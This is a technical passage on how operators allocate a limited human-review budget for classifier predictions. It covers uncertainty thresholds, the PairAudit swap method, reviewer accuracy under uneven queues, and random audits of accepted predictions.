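An operator with capacity for only *H* reviews can limit the load in several ways. One is to recompute the percentiles on recent predictions. Each case can then be routed as it arrives, but the load still varies from day to day. Another is to collect a batch, rank it by uncertainty and review the top *H*, which fixes the load but makes cases wait for the batch to close. A third is to reserve a minimum number of reviews for each predicted class and fill the rest by uncertainty rank.

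The shifted class mix from earlier shows how these differ. The example assumes that each class keeps its old error rate, which gives 965 errors in 10,000 predictions. It also assumes that the ranking orders predictions by their chance of error, and that errors are spread evenly within the batches that the two old thresholds mark out in each class.

| Rule | A reviewed | B reviewed | C reviewed | Total | Errors caught |
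|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old global threshold | 700 | 750 | 1,350 | 2,800 | 890 |
| Old separate thresholds | 1,400 | 300 | 300 | 2,000 | about 423 |
| Rank all cases, review the top 2,000 | 0 | 650 | 1,350 | 2,000 | about 767 |
| At least 200 from each class, then rank | 200 | 450 | 1,350 | 2,000 | about 762 |

Ranking catches far more errors than separate thresholds, but reviewers no longer see any class A predictions. Reserving 200 reviews for each class restores some checks on A and catches only about five fewer errors than ranking alone. The loss is this small because the most uncertain A predictions are nearly as likely to be wrong as the last B predictions in the queue. It would be larger for a class that the model almost never gets wrong.

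The best way to choose pixels for review also depends on the size of the budget. On the retinal photographs, Maganti found that concentrating on the riskiest pixels worked best when people could check 5% to 10% of them, and that taking some from every image worked best at 20% to 30%. The two approaches were less than a percentage point apart at 20%, but the pattern makes sense because a larger budget can cover the obvious cases and some others.

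Recomputing percentiles can hide a failing model. If uncertainty scores rise because the model is failing, the new threshold brings the review load back to its target by accepting predictions that the old one would have flagged. On the hospital scans, a new 90th percentile would have cut reviews from 27% to 10%, and the system would have accepted about 64 more nodules from the group where the model did little better than guessing. An operator who recomputes thresholds should therefore keep the old ones and track how many cases exceed them. A sudden rise in that number is a warning, but Yu and colleagues' results show that a model can fail without one.

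The choice of *H* depends on how many errors each additional review would prevent. Muric and Minton study this for two classes. Their system accepts "no" when *p*, the probability of "yes", is below a lower threshold and accepts "yes" when *p* is above an upper one. People review the cases in between. If *p* is accurate, reviewing a case prevents min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors on average, which is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, 0.2 when *p* is 0.8, and 0.05 when *p* is 0.95. Each widening of the band therefore prevents fewer errors per added review than the one before.

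The best review band for accuracy is symmetric around 0.5, which amounts to a single threshold on confidence. The best band for F1 usually isn't, because the cut-off between "no" and "yes" that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. If the best F1 is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4. The most useful predictions to review are then centred away from 0.5, so the two predicted classes need different thresholds.

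In Muric and Minton's simulation, with scores clustered near 0 and 1, the best F1 with a review load of 20% was about 0.93. Their company's system, which decides whether two records refer to the same thing, passed 0.985 with under 3% of cases in review and came close to 0.99 with under 5%. The extra two percentage points of review raised F1 by about 0.005. But they had no true labels for these records and calculated the F1 values from the model's own probabilities. If the model is overconfident, the real values are lower and further review raises F1 by more than they calculated.

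### Changing which cases fill the budget

Ranking predictions by uncertainty puts confident errors at the bottom of the list. Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, use a small part of a fixed budget to check whether a different queue would catch more errors. Their main tests use classifiers that label network activity as an attack or benign, and each test includes a type of attack absent from the training data.

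The method first queues the *H* least confident predictions for review, where *H* is 10% of the total. It then uses a second score, which measures how unusual a prediction is given the predictions for connected records, such as other traffic through the same server. Based on this score, the method proposes swapping up to a third of the queue for records outside it. The example below shows how the proposal is tested when *H* is 1,000.

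1. The method pairs 333 records that would enter the queue with 333 that would leave it.
2. Reviewers check both members of 25 randomly chosen pairs, which uses 50 reviews.
3. From these results, the method estimates the probability that the remaining swaps would catch more errors than they lose.
4. If that probability is at least 95%, and at least three pairs favoured one side or the other, the other 308 swaps go ahead. If it is below 5%, they are cancelled. Otherwise reviewers check more pairs.
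5. After a decision at this stage, reviewers check 308 records from the chosen side and 642 others from the original queue, which brings the total to 1,000.

| Dataset | Reviews | Errors caught by uncertainty ranking | Errors caught by PairAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW | 2,531 | 225 | 328 |
| CICIDS | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 |
| X-IIoTID | 1,419 | 440 | 781 |
| TON | 1,141 | 383 | 463 |

The gains came from the unfamiliar attacks. On X-IIoTID, reviewers caught 461 more errors on these attacks and 121 fewer on familiar traffic. The paired checks used 5% to 7% of the budget.

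PairAudit also limited the harm from a bad proposal. On a control dataset unrelated to security, the uncertainty ranking caught 1,120 errors, while making all the proposed swaps would have caught only 863. PairAudit rejected the swaps after 66 reviews and caught 1,097 errors.

Tao and Jiang chose the tasks retrospectively and assumed that reviewers never err. Trust Score, an older ranking method, caught more errors in total than PairAudit on two of the four datasets. Part of PairAudit's advantage may come from favouring one predicted class, because in these four tests it proposed records labelled "benign" first. PairAudit still did better than a plain uncertainty ranking that also put benign labels first on the two datasets where Tao and Jiang compared them.

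### How the queue affects reviewers

A reviewer's accuracy can depend on what else is in the queue, though the calculations so far treat it as fixed. *Too Much of the Same* reports an experiment in which 226 people each sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". The pictures were drawn from cases that a classifier had passed to people, and 10%, 50% or 90% of them showed smooth galaxies, depending on the group.

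| Share of smooth galaxies in the queue | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

People also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority, probably because they expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, people with an uneven queue were more likely to be wrong when they switched to the other answer. Nobody told participants the mix or whether their answers were right. Simply warning reviewers that a queue is uneven might help.

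Earlier research on visual search suggests the opposite. *Too Much of the Same* summarises it as showing that people miss more targets when targets make up 10% or less of what they see, and that this holds for trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening. Searching a picture for a hidden object differs from choosing between two labels, so both results could be true. But looking for the model's mistakes is arguably closer to search, so reviewers may miss more of them when nearly every label in the queue is correct. This concern applies more to separate thresholds, which sent fewer errors to review than the global threshold did in the three-class example.

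There is little evidence on reviewer fatigue. Singh and colleagues warn that a heavy load could raise reviewers' error rate over a long shift, but they didn't measure it. Accuracy in the galaxy experiment stayed level throughout, though 150 pictures is far less than a day's work. An operator can measure fatigue by adding cases with known answers to the queue at different times of day.

### Checking some of the accepted predictions

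Updating the thresholds from only the cases labeled in review shrinks the review load each time, because those cases are the most uncertain ones. Suppose an operator reviews the most uncertain fifth of predictions, then recomputes the 80th percentile from their scores alone. The new threshold sits at the 96th percentile of all predictions, so the review rate drops from 20% to 4%. Another round takes it to 0.8%. With a plain percentile threshold, the operator can avoid this by using the scores of all recent predictions, which requires no labels.

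Thresholds based on error rates or recalibration require labels, and labels from the review queue alone overstate a class's error rate. In the original three-class example, 15% of the A predictions reviewed under the global threshold were wrong, compared with 2% of all A predictions. An operator who took 15% as the error rate for class A would set a much stricter threshold than necessary.

The bias can also make a model look more reliable than it is, and that error tends to last. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a system that uses only expert reviews to learn how reliable each confidence level is. Suppose answers at one level are right 70% of the time and the system should accept only levels above 80%. There is a 15% chance that at least nine of the first ten reviewed answers are right. If that happens, the system starts accepting answers at that level,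 experts stop seeing them, and no new labels arrive to correct the estimate.

Saketos and colleagues avoid this by acting on a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. In a run of 50,000 queries, nine right answers in ten reviews would give an estimate of only about 16%, so reviews would continue. With 90% of answers right, a level would need about 360 reviews to pass an 80% cut-off. The method also accounts for the delay each new review adds to the queue. But it assumes that the accuracy of each level never changes, so a decline can go unnoticed once the system has accepted a level.

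The operator can fill this gap with a random audit, sending a small random sample of accepted predictions to reviewers and weighting each one by the number it represents. In the original three-class example, separate thresholds accepted 400 C predictions, of which 140 were wrong. A 10% audit would check 40 of them and find about 14 errors, each representing ten, which gives an estimate of 140. Adding the 60 errors from the ordinary queue gives 200 errors in 500 predictions, which matches the true figure. An estimate from a sample this small is typically off by about 30 errors in either direction, but the sample isn't biased towards uncertain cases. It can also find confident errors that no uncertainty threshold would flag.

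Each class needs its own audit sample, and accurate classes need larger ones. If reviewers find no errors among *n* audited predictions, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1% of accepted A labels are wrong, the operator therefore needs at least 300 checks, which might take several weeks.

These checks show whether the thresholds still work, but they use part of the same review budget. In the example with the shifted class mix, 100 random checks of accepted predictions would find two or three errors, while the last 100 reviews in the top-2,000 ranking would catch about 18.

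Audit labels can also run out. A threshold looks better than it is when tested on the labels used to set it, so Li, Liu and colleagues used separate groups of patients to adjust the risks, set the thresholds and test the result. They had only 28 deaths to divide among the three groups, which left too few in each. They calculate that an operator would need about 55 patients just to set thresholds, because that many gives a 90% chance of including the nine deaths that a separate threshold requires.
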